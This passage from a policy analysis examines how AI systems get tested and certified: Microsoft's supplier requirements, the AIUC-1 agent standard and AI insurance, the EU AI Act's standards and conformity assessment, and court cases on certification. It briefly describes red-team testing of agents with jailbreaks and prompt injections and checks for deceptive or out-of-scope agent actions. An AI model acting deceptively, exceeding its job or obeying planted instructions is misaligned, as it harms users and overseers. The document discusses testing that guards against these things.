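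Version 12 removed the inconsistency by relaxing the rules. Suppliers no longer have to do red teaming, and suppliers of sensitive systems can choose between the letter and the certificate, as other suppliers can. Microsoft also removed the term "sensitive use" from most of the AI requirements that had contained it. A company that screens university applicants now faces much the same rules under Section K as a company that sorts photographs.

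### Which suppliers the requirement binds

A supplier has a financial reason to comply only if it earns enough from Microsoft to cover the cost of proving compliance. Microsoft doesn't publish a price for the assessment, and says only that the cost varies with the scale of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the letter costs $20,000 a year and an ISO 42001 certificate $50,000. A supplier that earns a margin of $30,000 a year from Microsoft would pay for the letter but not the certificate, and one that earns $10,000 would give up the work.

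A certificate can become cheaper than the letter when other customers want proof too. The letter covers Microsoft's own requirements and the supplier's work for Microsoft, so it is of little use to another buyer. If three customers each demanded their own $20,000 assessment, the supplier would pay $60,000, more than the price of a $50,000 certificate that all three accepted. By accepting ISO 42001, Microsoft gives its suppliers a reason to get a certificate they can also show to other customers. Some American public agencies already look at ISO certificates when a vendor's fact sheet is too vague to judge the product. If enough large buyers did the same for AI, ISO 42001 could become a de facto standard even if none of them required it.

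Microsoft increased the number of companies that need outside proof when it extended the rules to deployers, but it also let suppliers of sensitive systems choose the letter, and they were the only group that had no alternative to the certificate. Version 12 also lowered costs for some publishers. Under version 11, a supplier that wanted to rely on certificates alone had to submit three, for security, privacy and AI. Version 12 requires only ISO 42001 for AI work, and the other two only if the rest of the supplier's work calls for them.

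The requirement probably affects the companies with the most powerful models least. Microsoft treats suppliers of large language models and general-purpose models as publishers, so the requirement covers these companies in principle. However, it does not apply where a supplier can identify a provision in its contract that overrides it. A small firm seeking its first order from Microsoft is unlikely to secure such a provision, but a developer whose model Microsoft badly needs might, just as Anthropic was in a strong enough position to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

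### The precedent of payment cards

Microsoft is itself subject to a similar arrangement. Companies that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which is maintained by a council the industry set up. Microsoft must comply with the standard, and it requires suppliers that process card payments on its behalf to provide evidence that they comply too. The duty passes from Microsoft to its suppliers as it would under a flow-down clause in a government contract, although the standard comes from a private body.

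The card companies usually adjust the proof they require to the size of the risk. A business that processes a large volume of payments needs an outside assessor, while a smaller one can often fill in a questionnaire signed by one of its officers. One exception is a supplier that stores the payment data of Microsoft's customers, which needs the highest level of certification. Section K has no such scale. It requires outside proof from a two-person company with one simple AI tool as well as from a company with thousands of staff, and after version 12 the requirement is the same whether the tool sorts photographs or helps to diagnose cancer. Microsoft could spare the small firm the expense by accepting its signature for low-risk tools, and ask the supplier of the diagnostic system for a test of how often it is wrong.

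## Insurers that require testing of AI agents

The ISO 42001 certificate that Microsoft accepts from its suppliers covers how a company manages its AI. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision), also requires the agent itself to pass tests every three months. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wrote the standard and sells insurance for the agents it certifies.

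Most insurers seem to ask for far less. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing agents. Trout and some co-authors disclose that they work for AIUC, so they have an interest in insurers asking for more tests.

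### How an insurer can make a test binding

An insurer can refuse to cover an AI agent that has not been tested, though it cannot order the developer to test it. If the developer's customers will sign only with an insured seller, the developer in practice needs the test to win the contract. The insurer keeps some power after the policy starts, because a lapsed certificate may give it grounds to dispute a claim. According to Trout and colleagues, ISO 27001 certificates already work this way in cyber insurance.

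A milder method is to charge untested sellers more. Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula with adjustments for the type of system, the industry and the chance of many claims at once. Without those adjustments, it is

premium = (probability of a loss × cost of a loss × usage) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sells an agent that handles a million conversations a year. An insurer with no test results assumes that one conversation in 50,000 will lead to a claim, at an average cost of $5,000. It expects 20 claims costing a total of $100,000, and charges $125,000 to make a 20% profit margin. If tests suggest one claim in 100,000 conversations, the premium falls to $62,500. Testing would be worthwhile for the seller if it cost less than the $62,500 it saved, even if no customer had asked for it. Discounts in older kinds of insurance are smaller. Cyber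 insurers, for example, give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, which would save this seller $31,250.

As with Grossman's boxes of apples, the insurer should expect sellers that show no results to be worse than average, and charge them more.

### What AIUC-1 tests, and who does the testing

AIUC launched the standard in 2025 and revises it every quarter. It has more than 50 requirements, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Many call for documents or safeguards. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists several that call for outside tests at least every three months. Testers check whether the agent produces harmful output, such as deception or high-risk advice, and whether it acts outside its job, as a shop's chatbot would if it gave medical advice.

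The security tests include jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent will read. For hallucinations, the standard requires safeguards such as visible citations, and the agent must pass an outside evaluation. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other standards and frameworks, including ISO 42001, and find that only AIUC-1 sets minimum scores for agents.

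AIUC does much of the work itself, as Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, explains:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and revise the standard | AIUC |
| Accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Audit documents and controls every year | An accredited auditor that the seller chooses |
| Test the agent every three months | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Sell the insurance | AIUC |

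Schellman was the first accredited auditor. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says auditors review the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* puts the whole process at about four to ten weeks.

AIUC neither makes nor buys the agents, so these are third-party tests. They also come much closer to measuring a product than anything Microsoft requires under Section K. But Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent the certificate covers, and with which tools and data. A buyer could easily end up using a different agent. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects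 only the annual audit.

### Certified companies and their cover

The certified companies include sellers of voice, legal and coding agents. ElevenLabs says it was the first voice AI company to qualify, after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Harvey says it was the first in legal AI. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable, which sells a coding agent, followed in August 2026.

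ElevenLabs' policy covers financial loss from hallucinations and data leakage, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist. Trout and colleagues report that separate AI policies can also cover copyright claims and damage to reputation. These policies pay out at most $50 million, a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest users of agents will want.

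Munich Re and Armilla sell AI insurance too, and Armilla has offered a narrower product, a performance warranty, which pays if a product does worse than its seller promised. For example, if a seller promised that its software reads 95% of invoices correctly and it managed only 90%, the buyer could claim. A test on the buyer's own invoices would be a good basis for setting the price, because it would measure almost exactly what the warranty covers. Trout and colleagues do not describe the tests Armilla uses.

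AIUC's tests measure the insured loss less directly. They show only how often an agent gives a harmful answer, so the insurer still has to estimate how many of those answers will lead to a claim and how much each claim will cost. However, the broader policy can cover the actual damage, while a warranty might pay the same for a misread $20 invoice as for a misread $2 million one.

### Exclusions in ordinary policies

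Many companies have some AI cover by accident, because their older liability and cyber policies do not mention AI and so may cover the harm it does. Insurers call this *silent coverage*. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Insurers never priced this risk, and it is growing. US consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, 140% more than in 2024.

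Insurers have responded with exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, filed forms that let American insurers, from January 2026, exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. Businesses typically buy these policies to cover claims for injury or property damage. The forms define generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video and code. Trout and colleagues note that this definition covers both a chatbot that drafts emails and an agent that moves money, though their risks are very different.

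W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions of their own. US regulators have approved more than 80% of the forms that insurers submitted. That figure doesn't measure how many policies exclude AI, because an insurer can get a form approved and then leave it out of most of its contracts. Trout and colleagues don't report how many policies contain an exclusion.

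An exclusion gives a company a reason to buy separate AI cover, and Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects "repurchase demand". But the company could instead use less AI, as Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Exclusions lead to more testing only if companies buy the new cover and the insurers selling it require tests.

### Can insurers price the risk?

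Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but AI agents have produced few, and those go out of date quickly. AIUC estimates that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. If claims fell at the same rate, a premium based on the 2023 figures would have been five times too high two years later. Trout and colleagues concede that the data are noisy, and they think the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. The best-known case in 2022 was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths.

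Trout and colleagues would rely on tests, which measure the agent as it is now, and they cite nuclear power as a precedent. Early nuclear insurers had almost no accident data, but they estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. A government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000. This is encouraging, but nuclear insurers sent engineers to inspect a small number of plants that changed slowly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of developing a product, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for a nuclear plant and eight months for an AI agent.

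### Do the tests predict losses?

Tests can reveal differences between AI systems. Researchers who tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar ability got very different results, apparently because the developers had built different safeguards. But Trout and colleagues offer no evidence that agents with an AIUC-1 certificate cost insurers less than agents without one, and they say insurers still have to learn which tests best predict losses.

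Tests can still miss rare failures. ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests averaged 417 per category, and 417 attempts would miss a one-in-1,000 failure about 66% of the time. Adversarial prompts help expose failures by making them more common, but the resulting failure rate is a poor guide to the rate ordinary customers will see.

Cyber insurance provides some indirect evidence that insurers can make their clients safer. In a German survey, cyber losses rose by around 70% over four years at insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. The insurers may have caused the difference, or careful companies may have been more likely to buy insurance. Trout and colleagues lean towards the first explanation but acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical.

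### One fault, many claims

The shared faults that worried Tomei and colleagues are a serious problem for insurers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. Its average payout would be $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will hardly ever pay more than $20 million in a year. If they all come from one shared fault, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Premiums of $12 million a year could support the insurer if the losses are independent, but not if they all come from a shared fault.

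Insurers currently deal with this by keeping limits low and excluding failures of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues consider such exclusions the most workable approach for now, and would extend them to hallucinations that originate in the model. These exclusions protect the insurer but could remove much of what the customer wanted to insure. Trout and colleagues also admit that, without good records, it is often impossible to tell whether a false answer came from the model or from the way the seller set it up. A customer who buys cover for hallucinations could therefore still end up in a dispute over what caused one.

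### A tester that profits from sales

AIUC earns more when more companies pass its tests. Zeltser, like Dranove and Jin, points to credit rating agencies, whose ratings were too generous before the 2008 financial crisis. Sellers can also pick a lenient auditor, though AIUC's control of the technical tests limits how much this helps them.

AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. The description of Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, says the tester has "skin in the game". According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies, plus a contingent commission. Contingent commissions usually depend on how profitable the policies are, so AIUC would lose some income if it certified bad agents. But the partner insurer would bear most of the loss, and AIUC would still keep its ordinary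 commission.

Kvist has defended the model by comparing it with car safety. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," he told Fortune (2025). But the American insurers who set up a crash-testing institute, like those who founded Underwriters Laboratories, paid for the accidents themselves, so they had much more to lose from a lenient test than a company that earns commission.

### Do buyers insist on it?

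In a Geneva Association survey that Trout and colleagues cite, over 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. However, wanting insurance for their own companies doesn't put pressure on sellers unless they also refuse to buy from sellers that have none.

Neither Trout and colleagues nor Zeltser documents a customer rejecting a seller for lacking AI insurance or an AIUC-1 certificate. Harvey quotes a statement that "every enterprise security team" is asking whether it can trust AI agents, but a buyer can ask that question and accept an answer other than insurance or a certificate. Zeltser writes that the clearest reason for a seller to get certified "would be buyers asking for it", and adds that early adopters may benefit even without such demand.

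The consultant Neely (2026) greatly exaggerates in *AIUC $40m* by writing that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one". Companies have deployed agents widely while nearly all insurance policies made no mention of AI. AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard with real tests and a pass mark, but there is no good evidence yet that economic pressure forces anyone to meet it.

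## European standards that law turns into a route to market

AIUC-1 binds a seller of AI agents only if customers or insurers insist on it. The European Union gives some voluntary standards more force. Under its AI Act of 2024, a company that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the legal duties that the standard covers. A company can still sell its product without following the standard, but it must then prove in some other way that it has met those duties. By October 2026 the EU had listed only one standard for AI, which covers how a company works rather than how well its AI performs.

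### The presumption of conformity

A *harmonised standard* is one that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked Europe's standards bodies to write. For AI, two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards through a joint committee. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

Once a standard is on the list, authorities must presume that a high-risk system built to it meets the Act's requirements. This *presumption of conformity* applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. Following a standard on logging would therefore help a company accused of keeping poor logs, but not one accused of using bad training data.

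According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to show that the product does not conform. A company that uses its own method has to demonstrate conformity itself.

A voluntary standard can become economically binding when using another method raises the risk of rejection. Suppose, with invented figures, that following the standard costs a developer €200,000. Using its own method costs €150,000 but adds a 10% risk that an authority rejects the product, which would lose the developer €1 million in sales. The expected cost of using its own method is then €250,000, so the developer follows the standard, even if no customer has ever asked about it. The duties behind the standard are binding in law (de jure), and the developer must meet them to sell in the EU.

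### A hiring tool on its way to market

Most of the Act's duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Some are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants must first test it against measures and thresholds that the company has chosen in advance. The Act does not set those thresholds, so one developer might require its tool to agree with experienced recruiters on 80% of applications, and another on 95%. Both must state the tool's accuracy in the instructions they give to buyers, which is more than most vendors disclosed on the American cities' fact sheets. But buyers will struggle to compare the two figures if the developers tested their tools on different applications.

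The company may also try the tool on real vacancies before selling it, alone or with an employer, provided it follows a testing plan. To check whether the tool rejects one ethnic group more often than another, it needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law normally restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets developers use such data if synthetic or anonymous data would not be adequate. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

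Next comes the formal assessment, which the Act calls *internal control* because the company does it alone. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The company:

1. verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
2. examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems
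3. verifies that it designed and developed the tool in the way the documentation describes

The company then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool and registers it in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to see the test results before the tool goes on sale.

The declaration is a much stronger attestation than the one California's order would have vendors sign. The law requires the company to test, keep the evidence and show it to the authorities on request. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As with the False Claims Act, much of the declaration's effect depends on how often anybody checks.

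The company has to repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for tools that keep learning after the sale. Changes to these tools do not count as substantial if the developer planned and documented them at the first assessment. A developer that plans to retrain its tool monthly on new applications can therefore avoid twelve assessments a year. The exception is sensible, but describing future changes carefully does not guarantee that the tool will still be accurate after them.

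### Which systems need an outside assessor

An outside assessor under the Act is a *notified body*, an organization that a national authority has approved and reported to the Commission. Whether a developer needs one depends on the kind of system:

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and courts | The developer alone | 2 December 2027 |
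| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

For biometrics, fully following a standard shifts the burden of proof and also lets a developer avoid outside assessment by a notified body. Sellers of face recognition cannot use that exemption until the standards on accuracy and robustness exist. If they are still missing when the rules start to apply, every such seller will need the assessment. Publishing the standards will therefore reduce outside checking, unless sellers choose to have it anyway.

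A notified body audits the developer's quality management and reads the technical documentation. It can ask for more tests, and can run its own if the developer's don't satisfy it. The Act therefore allows for third-party testing of a biometric product but doesn't guarantee it. The developer normally chooses the notified body, which encourages the search for lenient assessors that Dranove and Jin described. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the public body that supervises the market does the assessment instead.

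The 2026 amendments made the Commission responsible for any outside assessment required for a high-risk system that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf and can lose the job if it does the work badly. The developer still pays the fee. A hiring tool built on its developer's own model would still need no outside assessment.

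Using AI in a regulated product does not by itself make an outside check mandatory. If the law on a product lets the manufacturer assess it alone by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer may still do so, provided those standards also cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The manufacturer may instead follow *common specifications*, which are technical rules that the Commission can write itself. The amendments also moved machinery out of this system, and the Commission will write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law.

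The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other systems that developers now check themselves. Before doing so, it must consider how well this internal control is working and whether there are enough notified bodies to carry out the assessments. Considering the supply of notified bodies seems wise, given CMMC's shortage of assessors.

### One standard listed and the rest late

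In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The first finished standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to list it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks new technology rules. The other standards were still in development in October.

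EN 18286 deals with governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and it corresponds to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in claiming that "This standard changes everything." If a developer of hiring software follows the standard, it gets the presumption of conformity for the way it runs its business. The standard doesn't help it prove that the software ranks applicants accurately or fairly, so a buyer learns about as much from it as from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard.

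A company also cannot simply reuse the ISO 42001 certificate that Microsoft accepts from its suppliers. The Commission considers the goals and definitions of ISO 42001 a poor match for the quality management that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. A firm that sells to Microsoft and also sells hiring software in Europe may therefore need to follow both. Much of the paperwork probably overlaps, but a firm that follows both saves less money than it would if a single standard served both purposes.

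### How the 2026 amendments moved the dates

The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amendments, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The reasons stated in the amending law include late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, 2026).

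The Commission had proposed that the rules apply six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were ready, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament and the national governments rejected this in favour of fixed dates.

With fixed dates, the duties may start before the standards exist, and each company would then have to work out for itself how to prove that it complies. The Commission's version would have avoided this, but the start of the law would have depended on when a committee finished the standards. A company that wanted to delay the rules would have had a reason to prolong the discussions through its committee members.

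If the standards are late again, the Commission can use common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission's *Article 41*. A company that does not follow the specifications must justify its own solution as equivalent, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.40-42*.

The high-risk rules apply to a system first sold before the relevant date only if its developer later changes the design significantly. For example, a company that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers without an assessment. This gives developers a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements big enough to count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

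### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models by October 2026. It points developers instead to a code of practice drafted by independent experts. The Commission published the code in July 2025 and later endorsed it.

By August 2025 the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

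The safety chapter applies only to the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*. Signatories promise to evaluate these models for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They must also have qualified outside evaluators test each model, unless they have already shown a similar model to be safe or have searched for suitable evaluators and found none.

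This comes closer to a third-party test than anything the Act requires of a hiring tool. But the code sets no common pass mark. Each developer defines the level of risk it considers acceptable and judges its own model against it, much as Microsoft's suppliers set their own limits for error. Other commitments apply to the company itself. One requires it to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking its risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers this requirement.

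A developer that has not signed the code must still comply with the law. If its model poses systemic risk, it must evaluate the model, carry out adversarial testing and document the results. It must also show the Commission that its own methods are an adequate alternative. The Commission has warned that companies in this position may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because it will know less about how they work. The Commission has been able to impose fines under these rules since 2 August 2026.

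The amending law states explicitly that signing a code does not give a developer the presumption of conformity, and it describes the codes as having "limited legal effect". In practice the difference may be smaller than this suggests, because the Commission both judges whether the code is adequate and enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it would find it awkward to fine a company for following an approved code. The code mostly helps developers by letting them predict what the regulator will accept, which developers in the United States lacked a way to do in 2026.

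### The EU's model clauses for public buyers

The Act regulates sellers regardless of what buyers ask for. European public buyers can also write similar duties into their contracts, and a Commission-supported network of buyers has drafted model clauses they can use. These clauses are voluntary and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a "light" version for other systems that could still harm people's safety or rights.

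According to a comparison on the Oregon State Bar's technology law site, both versions of the clauses require the supplier to run a risk management system that includes testing, keep documentation and logs, and deliver an appropriate level of accuracy. An annex covers accuracy measures, and a buyer could use it to set a minimum level.

The high-risk version also requires the supplier to pass a conformity assessment before delivery, covering its quality system, its technical documentation and the consistency of its development process. The Act requires developers of hiring software to check the same three things themselves, so the clause does not give the buyer an independent measurement of the product. But the buyer can also audit the supplier "at any time during the term", and a competent buyer could use that right to examine more than the paperwork. The light version includes neither the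 assessment nor the audit right.

The assessment comes after the award but before delivery, so it is a condition of performance, like the government's tests under GSA's clause. The European clauses are more specific about what the supplier must do and document.

There is little evidence that buyers use the clauses. The Oregon article calls them "battle-tested" and says private companies are increasingly adopting them, but it names no contract that uses them. The law firms it quotes write only that private buyers *may* find the clauses useful or *can* adopt them. The delay to the Act should make the clauses more useful, since their drafters meant them to apply until the Act was fully in force. A city that buys a hiring tool in early 2027 cannot yet rely on the Act's high-risk rules, but it can put most of those rules into its contract.

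### When a public buyer must accept other proof

A European public buyer that wants evidence of testing has less freedom than the FBI or Microsoft. The EU's main procurement directive, from 2014, lets buyers ask for a test report or a certificate from an outside body but limits their power to insist on a particular one.

If the buyer describes what it wants by naming a standard, it must add the words "or equivalent". It cannot reject a product for following another standard if the seller proves that the product meets the need equally well. If the buyer asks for a certificate from a named body, it must accept one from an equivalent body. A German city that asked for a certificate from a German laboratory would have to consider one from a Portuguese laboratory.

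The rule is stricter for a seller with no certificate at all. The buyer must accept other evidence, such as the manufacturer's technical file, only if the seller had no access to the certificate or could not get it in time, through no fault of its own. The seller must also prove that its product meets the requirement. A firm that went without the certificate because it thought it too expensive would have a weak case, but one that applied promptly and found every assessor booked until after the deadline would have a strong case. American defence contractors faced the prospect of such delays under CMMC, and a similar rule would have given some of them a way to bid.

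Like the presumption of conformity, the equivalence rule leaves the named standard as the easy route and puts the burden of proof on anyone who takes another. The usefulness of the alternative depends on the kind of evidence. Two auditors who apply the same management standard should reach similar conclusions, so their certificates are easy to treat as equivalent. Accuracy tests are harder to compare, because a 98% score on another laboratory's photographs might reflect better or worse performance than 98% on NIST's. A buyer without technical staff could easily accept a weak test as equivalent or reject a good one.

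The directive governs public buyers, so a private company such as Microsoft can insist on any certificate it likes, within the limits of competition law. But private bodies can also face limits on what they refuse. In its 2012 *Fra.bo* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice applied the rules on free movement of goods to a private certifier.

### Do private committees write the law?

The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Under the European system, a committee of CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, is the first to decide what that means for, say, a hiring tool. Critics object that such committees in effect write the law. Their members are unelected, and large companies can more easily afford to send staff to years of meetings than a charity or a small firm can. Readers may also have to pay to see the resulting standards. iTeh Standards' *Artificial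 intelligence* (2026) offers EN 18286 as a download "after purchase".

The first defence of this arrangement is that the Commission controls the process. It decides which legal requirements a standard should cover, and its officials attend the committee's meetings to point out problems, though they do not draft the text. For many other laws the Commission hires consultants to judge whether a standard is suitable, but for the AI Act it decided to do this itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. If it refuses to list a standard, companies that follow it get no presumption of conformity.

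The committee is also broader than the objection suggests. Slides from the Council of the EU list researchers, consumers and non-governmental organizations among the committee's members, and describe a special task group to bring in others. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardization, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Companies can also choose not to use the standard.

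The freedom to prove compliance another way is the weakest part of the defence. If doing so costs much more, most companies will do what the committee decided, and the small ones will have the least choice. The Commission's review is a better answer, but it depends on the Commission being willing to reject a text. The standards are already more than a year late and a fixed date is approaching, so officials will be under pressure to accept whatever the committee gives them.

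The EU could fix the lack of public access to harmonised standards. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that these standards are part of EU law, and that the Commission had therefore been wrong to refuse two non-profit groups free copies of four of them, three on toys. The same reasoning should apply to harmonised standards for AI.

The drafting has also drawn complaints about secrecy. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, questioned the Commission about its role in the AI standards, the transparency of the process and who can take part. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request comes at a useful time because the standards on accuracy and robustness, which will matter most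 to a rejected job applicant, are still being written.

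## Court limits on refusing untested products

A company may generally refuse to buy a product because it is untested, but it can break the law by agreeing with other companies to refuse. In Europe, a private certification body can also face legal limits if sellers need its certificate to sell their products. The leading cases concern a gas burner and a pipe fitting.

### A gas burner without a seal

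Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, a trade body, tested burners in its own laboratories and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its product twice and never got the seal. It then sued the association and ten of its members, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961).

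The full opinion, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports Volume 364* (1961), sets out the allegations. Radiant Burners said its burner was safer and more efficient than burners with the seal, and just as durable. It said the association had no objective standards and let competitors influence the tests. Six of the ten members it sued made gas burners. Two others distributed gas in northern Illinois and allegedly refused to supply it to any burner without the seal. Customers had no use for a burner they couldn't get gas for, so Radiant Burners lost its market.

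The trial court dismissed the case without hearing evidence, and the Court of Appeals agreed. In its view, the complaint did not show harm to the public, because sales of gas burners had not fallen appreciably and nobody had shown that customers were missing a better product. The Supreme Court had to decide whether one excluded manufacturer could sue without showing harm to the public.

The Supreme Court decided that Radiant Burners could sue. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. The Court held that an agreement to refuse gas for unapproved burners was illegal *per se*, meaning that the victim does not have to prove harm to the public. It did not matter that Radiant Burners was too small for its loss to affect the economy.

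The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the company still had to prove its allegations. The justices based their decision on the refusal to supply gas and said very little about the tests. They did not decide whether the association could run a biased seal programme if the distributors still supplied everybody, or whether distributors could jointly cut off a burner that a fair test had shown to be dangerous. That gap matters for AI because companies that agree on a safety test will nearly always say that they were worried about safety.

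### A pipe fitting without a certificate

Fra.bo, an Italian company, makes copper fittings that join water or gas pipes. To sell them in Germany, it wanted a certificate from DVGW, the German gas and water association, which is a private body. DVGW certified Fra.bo's fitting under its voluntary standard W 534 in November 2000. In June 2005 it cancelled the certificate over a 3,000-hour (125-day) test, according to a blog's summary of the case, *Can Article 28 EC (now Article 34 TFEU) be applied to a private-law certification body?* (2012).

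Like Fra.bo, a member of the European Parliament objected to DVGW's position. In a question to the Commission, *Obstacles posed by a German certification body to free competition in fittings*, Locatelli (2007) complained that DVGW had a monopoly on certifying such fittings and that various German laws mentioned its marks in a way that implied they were compulsory.

The EU treaty forbids member states to restrict imports from one another. Fra.bo sued in Germany, and the higher regional court in Düsseldorf asked the EU's Court of Justice whether this ban also applied to DVGW, as the FIREU Newsletter recounts. DVGW was not a state, and Germany had no decisive influence over its standards or certificates, although some of its members were public bodies.

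The Court of Justice held that it did. European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) lists the reasons:

- German law treated fittings with DVGW's certificate as compliant.
- DVGW was in practice the only body that could certify them. A seller could instead ask an independent expert for a report, but the difficulty and expense made this "of little or no practical use".
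- A seller without the certificate had great trouble selling. Water companies and their customers were free to agree on uncertified fittings, but almost all German customers bought certified ones.

The Court left the judges in Düsseldorf to decide whether the 3,000-hour test was justified. Under EU law, a restriction on imports can be lawful if it protects something important, such as health, and is no stricter than necessary. The Court's answer on imports also made it unnecessary to decide whether DVGW had broken competition law.

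It is less clear whether the ruling covers a certificate that customers insist on but no law recognizes. The Court cited both the effect on the market and German law's acceptance of the certificate. AIUC-1, the insurers' standard for AI agents, has no legal recognition, so a seller excluded for lacking it would have a harder case to make than Fra.bo did. The EU's harmonised standards do have legal force, though companies need not follow them. Fra.bo also had an alternative to certification, but the Court found that the company could not realistically use it.

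Schepel (2013) notes in *Case C-171/11 Fra.bo Spa v Deutsche Vereinigung des Gas- und Wasserfaches* that applying these rules to private bodies tends to alarm lawyers who care about private autonomy. Their concern is reasonable, since a private association can usually decide for itself what to approve, but few associations have as much power as DVGW over who can sell.

### One buyer or several

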